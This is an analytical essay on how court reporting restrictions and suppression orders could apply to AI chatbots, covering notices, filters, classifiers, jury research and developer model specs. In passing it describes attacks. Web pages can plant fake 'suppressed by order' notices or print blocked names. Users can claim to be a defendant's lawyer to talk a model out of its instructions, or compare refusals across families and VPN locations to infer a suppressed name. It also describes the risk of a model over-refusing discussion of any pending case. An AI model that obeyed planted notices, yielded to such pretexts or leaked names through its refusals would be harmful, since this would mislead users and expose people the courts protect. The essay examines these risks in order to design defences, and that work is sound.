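The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Third Party Courts Data License* (2026) describes plans to license approved organisations to analyse court lists and criminal outcomes in machine-readable form. A provider with that licence could check whether a judge had sentenced a defendant yet. But the notice doesn't mention reporting restrictions, and the licence may limit where in the world a licensee can process the data, which could be a problem for an American company. The data may also be poor. Opposition MPs told Sackman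 that the courts' own listings were accurate only about 4 percent of the time. In late August, Parsonson wrote that journalists were still locked out of Courtsdesk and that outsiders had no way to search criminal cases by a defendant's name.

Australia has no central register either. News Corp counted 859 suppression orders there in 2017 and 1,113 in 2023, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Open justice* calls those figures no doubt incomplete. Some courts send out their own notices. The ACT Supreme Court in Canberra, for instance, has emailed details of its orders since January 2022.

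The Parliament of South Australia's *Evidence (Suppression Orders) Amendment Bill 2006* (2006) proposed a register of suppression orders that anyone could inspect free of charge during office hours. An entry in the register would count as notice to the public both inside and outside the state. Under a rule like that, a company in California could be on notice of an order it had never seen.

After Google's email about the Grace Millane case, New Zealand's justice minister, Andrew Little, considered a central repository and told Scoop it would take "a wee while". The following year, the Courts of New Zealand's *Suppression and Statutory Prohibition* (2020) still made media representatives responsible for getting suppression information from the courts. The courts also email registered media representatives, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Reporting restrictions*. A provider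 might be able to register too, but somebody would have to turn each email into an instruction the software could follow.

Secrecy limits what registers can include. Some orders forbid reporting of their own terms, as the trial judge's order in the Nebraska case did. English courts can also make a superinjunction, which forbids people even to mention that the order exists, so no public register can list it. A private list for AI companies could include superinjunctions, but each company that received it would add to the risk of a leak.

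In its current proposals for English law, the Law Commission recommends that breaking an order should be contempt only if the court's directions and the rules on serving and publicising it were followed first. This would give courts a reason to publicise orders where they can. A court that wanted to bind AI companies would have to consider how those companies would learn of the order.

### Formal notice to a publisher

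The state could also tell publishers directly which material is a problem. The Law Commission proposed this in 2013 for older material online, so that publishers would not have to keep checking their archives against new cases.

The proposal would have exempted anything first published before the case became active, until the Attorney General sent the publisher a formal notice. According to 5RB's *Law Commission recommends contempt exemption for online archives*, the notice had to identify the article, its location and its offending contents, and state that a relevant case had since become active. A second notice would follow when the case ended, so that the article didn't stay offline longer than necessary.

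The government put the idea into a bill, but the press objected, even though the plan was meant to help it. Website operators who ignored a notice could have faced an unlimited fine or prison, according to Press Gazette. The Society of Editors thought the plan gave the Attorney General too much power and solved no pressing problem. Parliament's human rights committee considered it an improvement in principle but worried about the safeguards. In June 2014 the Attorney General announced that the government would drop the plan (Grieve, 2014, *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill*). He still thought it was balanced, but saw little point in a protection that the media didn't want.

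The exemption would have done little for a chatbot, which writes a new answer each time. The notice is a better template, but it would have to identify a case and a fact instead of a web page, since a chatbot's answer has no fixed location. The editors' objection would also be stronger, because one letter from a minister could remove a fact from millions of answers, and readers might never notice the gap. The second notice would matter more too, because a filter stays on until somebody switches it off, while an editor will probably hear that a big trial has ended.

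### Notices that a model can read

New Zealand courts print suppression notices at the top of their judgments, where a model with retrieval can find them. The New Zealand Supreme Court's *M (SC 29/2025) v R* (2025) opens with a notice continuing the suppression of the applicant's name, address, occupation and identifying particulars. A model that fetched the judgment would have this notice in its input, so it shouldn't try to work out who M is.

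The notice appears on the judgment, which is already safe to quote because it calls the man only M. A foreign news story or Facebook post that names him probably won't carry a notice. To apply the notice to that story or post, the model has to work out that M is the man named there, which is the inference the order is meant to prevent. The restriction also lasts "until further order", so a model that reads the notice a year later can't determine whether it still applies.

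Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, included a footnote in an order in a civil case, *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.*, that gives instructions to any AI agent reading the order. She added it because she was concerned that a lawyer was answering her questions by reading from AI output. The footnote isn't a reporting restriction. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote about it in Reason on 2 December 2026, said it wasn't clear whether such a note would change how any AI program behaves.

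A model might ignore a court's notice to AI agents if it finds the notice on a web page. Attackers hide commands in web pages to hijack AI systems, so developers train models not to obey instructions in retrieved text, and a court's notice looks much like one of those commands. If models obeyed every such notice, a convicted fraudster could put "suppressed by order of the High Court" on a web page and keep his record out of chatbot answers. A safer design would treat a notice as evidence that an order may exist, and only if it came from an official court website.

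Local news reports may be the most useful way for a model to learn of a restriction. New Zealand reporters often write that a defendant has interim name suppression, and British reporters that a boy can't be named for legal reasons. These phrases can appear within hours of a hearing, well before a provider learns of the order from a register or an email. A model that found a name in a foreign newspaper could check how local papers describe the same case before repeating it. This wouldn't catch orders that forbid any report at all, and an old article may describe an order that has since lapsed. But the check needs no cooperation from any court, and it might have stopped Google's summaries from naming Tim Jago.

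### Ways to hold an answer back

Retraining is the slowest remedy. A provider can train a model not to produce a name, but doing this for every new order would be expensive, and many orders would expire before the work was finished. Once an order expired, the provider would have to train the model to produce the name again. Current methods for removing information from a model also tend to hide it more than erase it, and a little further training can bring it back. Retraining does not affect names that the model finds by searching the web.

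Removing pages from retrieval works faster. If one foreign article contains the name, the provider can stop its system from fetching it. But other sites copy the article, as they did with reports of the Pell verdict, and blocking a page also removes its lawful content. Blocking works worst against jigsaw identification, because the page with the identifying detail may be a school newsletter that nobody would think to block.

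A name filter is simpler still, since it stops any answer that contains a listed name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer"; the answer broke off with an error message. Within days people had found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as going to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and fixed the error.

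ChatGPT's name filter was probably a crude way to prevent libel and had nothing to do with court orders, but it showed the problems such filters can cause. It blocked every David Mayer, including a theatre historian. Users could discover the list by trying names, and the error drew far more attention to those names than an ordinary answer would have. A website could also stop ChatGPT from reading a page by printing one of the names on it.

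A filter on a suppressed name can block many lawful answers. Suppose a New Zealand court suppresses the name of an accused man called Peter Hallam, and 24 other people in the country share it, including a dentist and a city councillor. In one week, 1,000 chatbot answers would mention a Peter Hallam, 60 of them about the accused. The filter blocks all 1,000, including 940 about other people.

The provider could block the name only if the answer also mentions a crime or a court. Suppose this catches 57 of the 60 answers about the accused and 47 of the other 940. Of the 104 answers blocked, 45 percent are still mistakes. Some of these will be about a Peter Hallam who is a lawyer or a witness, and a user who sees the answer blocked may conclude that he is the defendant. The other three answers about the accused still name him. The filter would also miss "Pete Hallam", a misspelling, or a description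 such as "the councillor's cousin who coaches rowing".

A classifier, a second model that checks each draft answer before the user sees it, can do better than a filter that only matches names. It can recognise a description of a person as well as a name, and it can distinguish a defendant from a dentist with the same name if the answer contains enough detail. But even a small error rate can block many lawful answers. Suppose a chatbot gives five million answers a day in one country, and 500 of them would break a restriction. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would block 475 unlawful answers and about 5,000 lawful ones. Running it only on answers about crime would block far fewer lawful answers, but it could miss a name that comes up in a conversation about another subject, such as rowing.

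The classifier also has to process the whole conversation, because a user can collect the school, the sport and the street in three separate answers. It has to finish before the user sees any text, but most chatbots display an answer as they write it. It needs access to the orders too, and a file of every suppressed name in a country would be a very attractive target for hackers. The provider could scramble the stored names, but a thief who knew how the scrambling worked could run the electoral roll through it and look for matches.

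A provider can give its model general instructions instead of a list of restrictions. It can tell the model never to identify an accused child or a person who reports a sexual offence, and not to volunteer the criminal record of somebody awaiting a jury trial. Such instructions work well for rules that apply automatically, without a court order. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice, for example, New Zealand now forbids anyone to publish a defendant's previous convictions once a case is heading for a jury trial on a more serious charge. A model can apply that rule if it knows the charge and the stage of the case.

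Instructions don't help when a judge makes an unexpected order about one adult, because the model can't work out from a general rule that this defendant is different. They can also make a model so cautious that it declines to discuss any pending case, even with a reader in Chicago who asks what happened in open court that morning. Users can try to talk a model out of its instructions, perhaps by claiming to be the defendant's lawyer. A sensible provider would probably combine general instructions for the automatic rules with a classifier for the orders it has received.

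### Where is the user?

Most online services estimate a user's location by looking up their network address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a database that matches addresses to places. These databases are usually right about the country but much less reliable about the state or city, which is a problem if a restriction matters mainly in Victoria or Glasgow. VPNs defeat this check. Roaming can also cause errors, because a phone abroad often connects through its home network, so a tourist from Chicago may appear to be in the United States while visiting Auckland.

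The country on a user's account changes less often than their location, but it can be years out of date, and some people use chatbots without an account. When the account and the current location disagree, the provider has to choose which mistake to risk. If it withholds the name whenever either one points to New Zealand, it will also withhold it from New Zealanders who live in London but whose accounts still list New Zealand. If it withholds the name only when both do, a tourist in Auckland will get it.

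When a news site or a bank builds a chatbot on a provider's model, users' questions usually reach the provider from the business's server, which may be in Virginia even if every user is in Melbourne. The provider then depends on the business to pass on the user's country or choose the right settings. A Melbourne news site has lawyers and good reason to do so, but a small company that sells a homework app may never have heard of suppression orders.

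These controls don't work on downloadable models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can run it on their own computers. The developer can't see where they are, add a new order to a filter or withdraw the copies. It can train the model to be cautious before release, but users can undo that with further training. A downloaded model without web access has no information about cases that arose after its training, so it poses little risk to a case that began with a recent arrest. Users can remove that protection by connecting the model to a search engine, which takes little skill.

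### When a refusal gives the name away

As the example of the rowing coaches showed, refusing to discuss one person can single him out. Users can also test for this deliberately. Suppose a court suppresses the name of a man from one of 30 rich families, and a user asks a chatbot about each family in turn. If the chatbot says it found no connection for 29 of them but can't discuss the other, the user can infer which family the man belongs to. If the chatbot applies restrictions by location, the user can also ask the same question with a VPN set to Auckland and then to Chicago. Anything that appears only in the Chicago answer is probably what the court suppressed.

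The best defence is for the chatbot to refuse by type of question. It would decline to say whether any named person is the unnamed defendant, and would give the same reply for all 30 families. The reply could explain that courts sometimes protect a defendant's identity and that the chatbot doesn't help people work it out. This reveals nothing about any one family as long as the wording and response time don't vary.

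That uniform reply, which neither confirms nor denies anything about anyone, also prevents a chatbot from correcting false rumours about people like Wayne Wright, the businessman whom Grok wrongly accused. A provider could make an exception where a reliable newspaper has already reported that a particular accusation is wrong, since repeating the report adds little to what the public knows.

### Can models identify people whom a court has anonymised?

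If models could easily identify people whose names a court has removed, blocking names and pages would do much less good. In the most direct test, *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) examined whether models including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and BLOOM could identify the parties in Swiss court decisions, which leave out their names. The best models could identify people from Wikipedia articles with the names removed, but they struggled with the court decisions. They succeeded only in cases where the researchers had already identified the people by hand, in what they call a painstaking process, and only when the researchers supplied a carefully chosen set of relevant news articles.

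That was reassuring in 2023 but is weak evidence about current systems. The successes suggest that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right articles, and a model with good search tools can now look for them itself. But the researchers chose cases they knew a person could solve. Many court decisions probably contain too little detail for anyone to identify the parties, even with good search tools.

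Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well models could infer traits such as location, age and occupation from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. The models were inferring traits rather than names, but jigsaw identification works by combining such traits to find out who someone is.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify the people behind online accounts. In one test they tried to match accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, using pairs they already knew belonged together. Their system picked out identifying details from the posts, searched for similar profiles, and then had a model compare the best candidates. Across their tests, it found up to 68 percent of the true matches while 90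 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

Defendants are harder to identify than these users, who had written a lot about themselves, because a court decision may offer only a town, an occupation and a date. But even 90 percent accuracy is worrying. A system that worked equally well on 1,000 anonymous defendants would correctly name about 680 of them and name the wrong person for about 76 more. As in Wright's case, a filter built from the courts' lists wouldn't stop those false accusations.

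## Do the restrictions still protect trials and children once names are online?

Even a provider with perfect filters would control only its own model's output. The suppressed name or criminal record might still be on foreign news sites, on Facebook and in other chatbots. Whether obeying the restriction does any good then depends on how many fewer people learn the information as a result, and on how much harm it causes when it reaches a juror or a child's neighbours.

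### Does publicity change verdicts?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether news coverage before a trial affects verdicts. In a typical experiment, some participants read news stories that make a defendant look guilty, perhaps by mentioning a confession or earlier convictions, while others read neutral stories. Everyone then watches or reads about the same trial and gives a verdict.

In 1999 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 44 such tests, with 5,755 participants, in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). People who had seen negative publicity were more likely to find the defendant guilty than people who had seen less of it or none (The Jury Expert, 2014). The average correlation was about 0.16. If half of all jurors would convict, that means about 58 of every 100 exposed jurors would convict, compared with 42 of every 100 unexposed jurors.

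A later meta-analysis of 45 publications by Hoetger and colleagues (2022) found that negative publicity modestly increased guilty verdicts by both individual jurors and whole juries, according to *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (Battista, Lanciano and colleagues, 2026). The effect was stronger when participants saw a lot of publicity and when less than a week passed before the trial.

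Nearly all of this evidence comes from mock juries. The participants are often students, the "trial" may be a few pages long, and the verdicts have no real consequences. Hearing the trial evidence also weakens the effect. The correlation is about 0.32 when participants give a verdict before the trial and about half that afterwards, and it shrinks further when the trial materials are more realistic.

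Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar, thinks the experiments greatly overstate the problem. He studied federal murder trials in the United States over three years and found that defendants with heavy publicity were convicted at the same rate as those with none, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*. Defendants with more publicity did receive longer sentences. He points out that defendants often wait six months to two years for trial, which gives jurors more time to forget the coverage than participants in experiments, who wait weeks at most.

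His comparison also has a weakness, because he counted articles without measuring whether they were hostile to the defendant. Famous defendants may also get better lawyers and more careful jury selection, which could hide a real effect. In a field study in Indiana, Devine and colleagues asked the judges in each case about publicity and found that it was linked to verdicts only where the evidence was neither weak nor strong. That is plausible, because publicity is less likely to sway jurors who are already sure of their verdict.

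Other work suggests that the bias can last. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) used a real trial and 115 people eligible for jury service to address judges' doubts that laboratory findings applied to their courts. Publicity probably changes some verdicts, mostly in heavily covered cases with evenly balanced evidence. Such cases are a small share of all trials. In one set of federal murder cases, 46 percent had received no publicity.

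### Do judges' warnings work?

Restrictions would matter much less if jurors could ignore what they had read, and US courts rely heavily on telling them to. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* reports that Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy tested whether jurors can do this, using 495 mock jurors on 96 juries. Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) says that asking jurors whether they can put publicity out of their minds, and instructing them to do so, has "limited efficacy". Courts also hope that deliberation will reduce the bias, but jurors who have seen publicity can pass their bias on to those who haven't.

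Part of the problem is that jurors can misremember where they learned something. In an earlier experiment by Ruva and others, jurors who had read publicity and then deliberated were more likely to mistake it for trial evidence. A juror who believes she heard something from a witness won't know to disregard it as news coverage.

Whether jurors follow an instruction to ignore evidence can also depend on the reason the judge gives. In 1997, Kassin and Sommers played mock jurors a taped confession and told them to ignore it. Jurors who were told that the tape was barely audible did ignore it, but those who were told that the police had obtained it illegally tended to use it anyway. Jurors seem willing to discard information they think is unreliable, but less willing if they think it is true. A warning may therefore work badly for an accurate criminal record, which is where an English court would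 most want it to work.

### What real jurors look up

Cheryl Thomas, a professor at University College London, surveyed 668 people who had served on juries in London, Nottingham and Winchester. In high-profile cases, 12 percent admitted looking online for reports of their case during the trial, compared with 5 percent in ordinary cases, according to Luft, in *MoJ report*. If those 12 percent were distributed at random, nearly four in five high-profile juries would have included at least one. The true figures may be higher, since Slattery (2010) notes that more jurors said they had seen information online than admitted looking for it.

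Thomas also found support for the "fade factor", the English courts' assumption that jurors forget old coverage. Most jurors who remembered any reports remembered ones published during the trial, although almost all the high-profile cases had received at least as much coverage beforehand. Slattery says a third of jurors in high-profile cases recalled some pretrial coverage. Luft says 4 percent, which may count only those who recalled nothing later. A fifth of the jurors in these cases who remembered coverage found it hard to put out of their minds.

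Forgetting may not reduce the effects of all publicity equally. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll found in 1990 that a delay weakened the effect of factual publicity, such as reports of earlier convictions, but not of emotional publicity, such as a report linking the defendant to a hit-and-run.

Some jurors who look things up don't know that they are breaking a rule. Thomas's team later interviewed 239 jurors after 20 London verdicts, according to the Law Gazette. Legal Current's *Some jurors in England and Wales confused about rule on internet use* reports that 23 percent of them misunderstood the rule. Most of those who misunderstood it were too cautious and thought they couldn't even check their email. But 5 percent of all those interviewed thought there was no restriction, and 2 percent thought they could research the case as long as it didn't influence them.

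### Jurors who ask a chatbot

The clearest documented case comes from Dallas, Georgia, where Lacy Boles was about to stand trial in June 2026 for murdering her husband, who she says killed himself in 2019. During jury selection, the court clerk told Judge Dean Bucci that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others waiting. Bucci held that person in contempt, released the rest of the group and moved jury selection to November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

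Bucci treated the chatbot much as judges treat any other research. Law & Crime reported that a juror in New Jersey caused a mistrial by looking things up during a recess, and a federal judge ordered the juror to pay $11,227.29, the cost of choosing the jury. That juror and the one who used the chatbot both told other people what they had found. A juror who tells no one about a chatbot's answer will probably never be counted in the statistics.

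A juror has to remember or find an old article, which covers only what its reporter chose to cover. A chatbot can address the juror's own doubt during the trial, leaving no time for the juror to forget the answer. A juror in the Boles case could ask whether a particular wound was consistent with suicide, get a page of confident forensic reasoning that neither side could cross-examine, and then ask a follow-up question. If the answer is wrong, the lawyers won't know that they need to correct it.

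Search engines already did some of this. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing a chatbot's answer with an article, though it would be fairly easy to do.

Reporting restrictions also don't cover everything that can spoil a trial. In October 2022 an Australian judge ended the trial of Bruce Lehrmann, who had pleaded not guilty to raping his former colleague Brittany Higgins, after an academic paper about sexual assault, taken from the internet, turned up in the jury room. Sarre (2022) estimated that the costs could exceed a million dollars. The paper in the jury room was not a report about Lehrmann, so no suppression order would have kept a chatbot from summarising it.

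### Does naming an accused child do lasting harm?

There is much less direct evidence on children than on juries. A fair test would compare children whom newspapers named with similar children whom they didn't. But judges tend to allow naming when the crime is especially serious, so the two groups differ from the start.

Researchers have better evidence on how employers treat applicants with criminal records. In an experiment published in 2003, the sociologist Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for jobs in Milwaukee. White applicants who reported a criminal record got callbacks from 17 percent of employers, against 34 percent for those who didn't. For black applicants the figures were 5 and 14 percent. The men who reported records were posing as adult offenders, but an employer who finds a juvenile conviction through a chatbot could easily react the same way.

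A 2010 review by Anthony Petrosino and colleagues covered 29 controlled trials with about 7,300 young people. It found that formally processing them through the justice system, instead of diverting them or letting them go, didn't reduce later offending and seemed to increase it. One explanation is that being labeled an offender does damage, and publicity would spread the label. But formal processing changes much else in a child's life, so the review supports anonymity only indirectly.

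The evidence that naming accused children puts them in physical danger comes mostly from notorious cases. In 1993, a judge let the press name Jon Venables and Robert Thompson after they were convicted of murdering the toddler James Bulger when they were ten. In 2001, the High Court banned publication of their new identities for life because it saw a real risk that somebody would attack or kill them. Few accused children attract that much hatred. The case for keeping an ordinary 15-year-old anonymous is that publicity plausibly harms job prospects and friendships, for which there is decent indirect evidence but very little direct proof.

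### When judges decide that it is too late

Two Australian rulings from 2026 show what courts do when the information is already public. The first concerned the family of Naveed Akram, who faces 15 murder charges over the shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025. His lawyers asked a Sydney court to suppress the names, addresses and images of his mother, brother and sister for 40 years. None of them is accused of taking part. They had received death threats, and men had banged on their door at night, according to *R v Akram* (2026), an AI-generated case summary from the legal software company LEAP.

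Akram's driving licence, which showed the family's address, had circulated widely online, and his mother had spoken to a newspaper within hours of the attack. At an early hearing, the magistrate Greg Grogin asked, "Hasn't the horse bolted on that?" (The Nightly), but he still granted a temporary order. Judge Hugh Donnelly dismissed the application on 2 April, according to the federal prosecutors' *Court updates* (CDPP, 2026). *Bondi terror accused can't shield family after threats* (Bolza) reports that he ruled the orders unnecessary because so many people had already shared the licence. Social media platforms and overseas publications would have been exempt from any order, according to CTV News.

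The other ruling came in a civil case. Ben Roberts-Smith, a former soldier, had sued several newspapers for defamation. The newspapers' side wanted to keep its settlement with a woman known as Person 17 secret for 50 years, but Roberts-Smith and two other media companies objected. Justice Nye Perram refused to make the order in the Federal Court of Australia's *Roberts-Smith v Fairfax Media Publications Pty Ltd (Suppression Orders)* (2026). News articles from May 2025 had revealed the substance of the settlement and were still online, and nobody had asked him to have them removed. The law allowed an order only if it was necessary to protect the administration of justice, and he reasoned that an order that won't work generally isn't necessary.

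Perram didn't find that the articles had broken his earlier temporary order. The information had quite possibly left the courtroom before he made the order. He therefore didn't reward a publisher for breaking an order and then calling it useless, though a later court might find it hard to avoid doing so.

Suppression can still be useful when a defendant is famous, because everyone in Australia may know the defendant's name without knowing a particular fact about the case. In September 2026 prosecutors obtained an interim suppression order in the separate criminal case against Roberts-Smith, and the CDPP lists the full hearing for August 2027.

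### Does partial secrecy still help?

Akram's barrister argued that the orders would "at least lessen" the danger to the family. He had a point, since an attacker would have to find the address, and each further publication makes that a little easier. But it takes only one violent man to harm the family, and he may be more willing than most people to search for the address.

A restriction can help protect a jury trial even if many people still learn the restricted information. If 20 percent of local adults know about a defendant's earlier conviction, the chance that nobody on a random jury of 12 knows about it is about 7 percent. If a restriction cuts that share to 5 percent, the chance rises to about 54 percent.

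The US Supreme Court recognised the value of partial secrecy in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record from journalists. Much of the information was public somewhere, but the Court thought records scattered among courthouses and police stations were very different from a summary in one place. It called the difficulty of finding such scattered records "practical obscurity". A chatbot can remove that obscurity in seconds, so keeping a name out of its answers protects more than keeping the name off one more website.

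Donnelly and Perram looked at what was online when they ruled, but pages later disappear and people forget. By 2040 hardly anyone may remember who a suspect's brother was, but a model trained on the 2025 coverage could still tell his new employer. The same goes for a child whose name appeared on Facebook for a week.

### Southport and the cost of silence

Restrictions can also do harm by leaving people uninformed. On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, who was 17, murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. A false story spread online that the attacker was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Riots followed across the country, injuring hundreds of people, including about 300 police officers. Police had made 1,280 arrests by the end of August.

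On prosecutors' advice, the police had released little about Rudakubana. Crime reporters and media lawyers told the authorities that contempt law had helped create an information vacuum, which false claims then filled. The Director of Public Prosecutions replied that Rudakubana's lawyers hadn't yet set out a defence, so he might have challenged all the evidence, and that reporting his past could have put the trial at risk.

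Parliament's Home Affairs Committee concluded in April 2025 that the lack of information had let misinformation grow, but that nobody could determine whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder. The Law Commission had likewise called this "an open question" a month earlier. The timing gives some reason to doubt that it would have. Police said soon after the attack that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and a judge let the press name him on 1 August, yet some of the worst riots came that weekend. Perhaps the facts came too late, or many rioters wouldn't have believed them.

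The Commission also warned that a correction can replace one prejudice with another, since a true statement can damage a trial as much as a false one. But it thought an official correction was less likely to be contempt when prejudicial rumours were already widespread. Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, wanted a statute to list facts that are generally safe to publish, but the Commission preferred guidance.

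In August 2025, police bodies issued guidance that recommends releasing a suspect's nationality and ethnicity in high-profile cases where, for example, public safety is at risk, as the Law Commission explains. That should give chatbots official information to retrieve in the first hours after an attack, when they would otherwise find mostly rumours. It won't settle whether to name a 17-year-old defendant, because a judge usually decides that. In Southport, a false story had been spreading for almost three days before the press could print the defendant's real name.

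## Should a model obey, and what are the arguments on each side?

Reporting restrictions raise separate problems for the company behind a chatbot and for the model itself, though people tend to discuss both as whether "the AI" should obey. Suppose a user in Liverpool had asked a chatbot for the Southport attacker's name on 30 July 2024, two days before a judge let the press print it. The company would have had to work out what English law required of it, while the model would have had a few seconds to answer from its training and whatever pages it could find.

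Unlike a company, a model can't be fined, hire lawyers, appeal or leave a country, and the law doesn't treat it as a person. Asking what a model should "decide for itself" means asking what its developer should train it to do when nobody has given it a specific instruction.

The company can often enforce a restriction without leaving the decision to the model. If an Auckland court's order reaches the provider, its staff can add the name covered by the order to a filter. OpenAI describes a roughly similar approach to unlawful third-party content in ChatGPT Search in a transparency report for the EU. It uses both software and staff, and it looks for such content itself as well as responding to outside notifications.

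The model's training matters in cases that the provider's staff don't catch. A youth court's anonymity rule applies without an order, the provider may not hear of a new order on the first night, and a model can work out a name that no filter contains. Even in these cases, there is good reason to keep the model's discretion narrow. A badly trained model can't phone the court to check and can repeat a misjudgement in every conversation, while an editor's misjudgement misleads only one newspaper's readers.

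### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of its description of how its models should behave, requires models to work within the applicable law, which may depend, for example, on where the user is and where the business using the model is. The examples don't include the country where the trial is taking place. If the law requires a model to leave something out, every affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, "without disclosing the redacted content itself".

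A separate privacy rule may matter more. OpenAI tells its models not to give out people's private or sensitive details, even when they are already online. The rule doesn't depend on the user's country, so it would probably protect a rape complainant in Chicago as well as in Leeds, even if a careless official had already released her name. The rule's effect on disclosing a defendant's criminal record is less clear, because OpenAI makes sensitivity depend partly on context and allows more disclosure about public figures.

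OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. The 2025 privacy rule was at the top level, called root, which no later instruction could override. The rule on local law was one level down, where OpenAI could change it but business customers and users could not. A news site that built a chatbot on OpenAI's model therefore couldn't switch off either rule.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the company adapts ChatGPT to particular countries, starting with a pilot for students in Estonia. It repeats the promise to tell users about legal omissions and adds that adaptation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". That is hard to reconcile with obeying a reporting restriction, which is meant to change which facts people see. If ChatGPT tells users in Manchester and Boston that the evidence against a man is strong, but tells only the user in Boston that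 the police obtained his confession by threats, the two have received different balances of facts.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the company's basic human rights commitments unchanged. The introduction to the root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information or breaking applicable laws, which Mowshowitz thinks is a bad change. The older introduction already mentioned breaking the law, but less prominently. Another new passage tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which should rule out hinting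 at a name the model can't give.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists the rule of law, privacy and access to information among the many values Claude should weigh. Claude should say so when it declines to help, but it doesn't always have to give a reason. This rule is easier to reconcile with a secret court order than OpenAI's promise to explain each omission.

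Google and X mostly handle restrictions as companies. Google takes legal complaints about its search results, and X withholds posts in the country whose law they break and shows a notice in their place. Both practices were designed for material that already exists when somebody complains, so they give little guidance on answers that Grok or Google's AI hasn't written yet.

### Obeying valid law

One position is that a model should obey the law that validly applies to its answer. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed argument for this in *Law-Following AI*. They want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse to act illegally for the people they serve. By agents they mean systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. They worry that a government staffed by obedient "AI henchmen" could abuse its power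 much more easily.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) connects the proposal to the ordinary law on people who act for others. An employee has to follow the law whatever the boss orders, so the boss can't profit by handing illegal work to someone else. Similarly, someone who may not lawfully post a complainant's name shouldn't be able to get a chatbot to post it.

Work on law-following AI focuses mainly on actions and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, rather than on chatbots that answer questions about court cases. But its general reasons for preferring law to a developer's own morals might still apply. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Cambridge meeting of more than 40 scholars, summarises these reasons. Democratic law is more legitimate than a company's principles. It comes from a small number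 of recognised sources, it is usually more precise than morality, and courts can settle disagreements about it.

Reporting restrictions have these advantages to different degrees. Parliament's decision to give complainants lifelong anonymity is legitimate, easy to find and fairly precise. The UK's strict liability rule is just as legitimate but far from precise, because it depends on how a fact might affect a particular trial. Individual orders can be precise but hard to find. A court usually decides whether a publication was contempt months after readers have seen it, which is too late to guide a model's response.

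I would expect an English media lawyer to object that strict obedience ignores how the law is enforced. Cases under the strict liability rule generally need the Attorney General's consent, which spares many publications that carry some risk. A model trained to avoid every possible breach would withhold thousands of remarks that no Attorney General would take to court. Participants at the Cambridge workshop raised the same problem in other fields, including European data protection, where automated checks could make rarely enforced rules stricter in practice than legislators intended. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that models probably shouldn't obey perfectly, at least for many laws.

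A defender of law-following could answer that the model should follow some rules more strictly than others. It would closely follow clear rules, such as the ban on naming a child in youth court or an order that the provider has received. For the vaguer rule on prejudice, it would avoid only the obvious risks, such as volunteering a robbery defendant's earlier robberies during his trial. This seems reasonable, but someone at the company then has to decide which laws deserve strict obedience, and much of the appeal of following the law was that it avoided such choices.

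### Answering unless an order forbids it

American free-speech law suggests a different default, under which a chatbot gives true information that is already public unless a court has ordered its provider not to. EFF's opposition to worldwide removal orders lends some support to this default, although it concerned search results. An order identifies what the provider must withhold, and the provider can challenge it. Without an order, a company that withholds information is guessing about the law, and its users go without the information.

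This default would have worked well for Catholics outside Australia who wanted to know about Pell's conviction. It also keeps a model from avoiding every pending case just because one might be restricted. OpenAI makes a related argument in a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, saying it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society.

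The policy works worst for the people with the least power. A celebrity's lawyers can get a court order and send it to every AI company the same day. A 19-year-old who has reported a rape has no order to send, because her protection comes from statute, and she may never learn that a chatbot is giving out her name. By the time she complains, the people she least wanted to find out may already know.

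Supporters could add an exception for private people, similar to the one in OpenAI's privacy rule. They could also define "public" more narrowly, to include names in a reliable newspaper but not names on an obscure forum. The Epstein files are a problem for any definition that relies on official sources, because the Justice Department itself released the victims' details. The exception for private people seems easier to defend, but supporters who adopt it must accept that a model should sometimes withhold true, public information without a court order.

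### Following the purpose of the rule

A model could instead protect the people whom reporting restrictions exist to protect, wherever the user or the trial is. It wouldn't identify accused children or sexual offence complainants, and it would avoid giving jurors prejudicial material during a trial. No major developer seems to have adopted this as a complete policy, but OpenAI's privacy rule follows the same logic for complainants.

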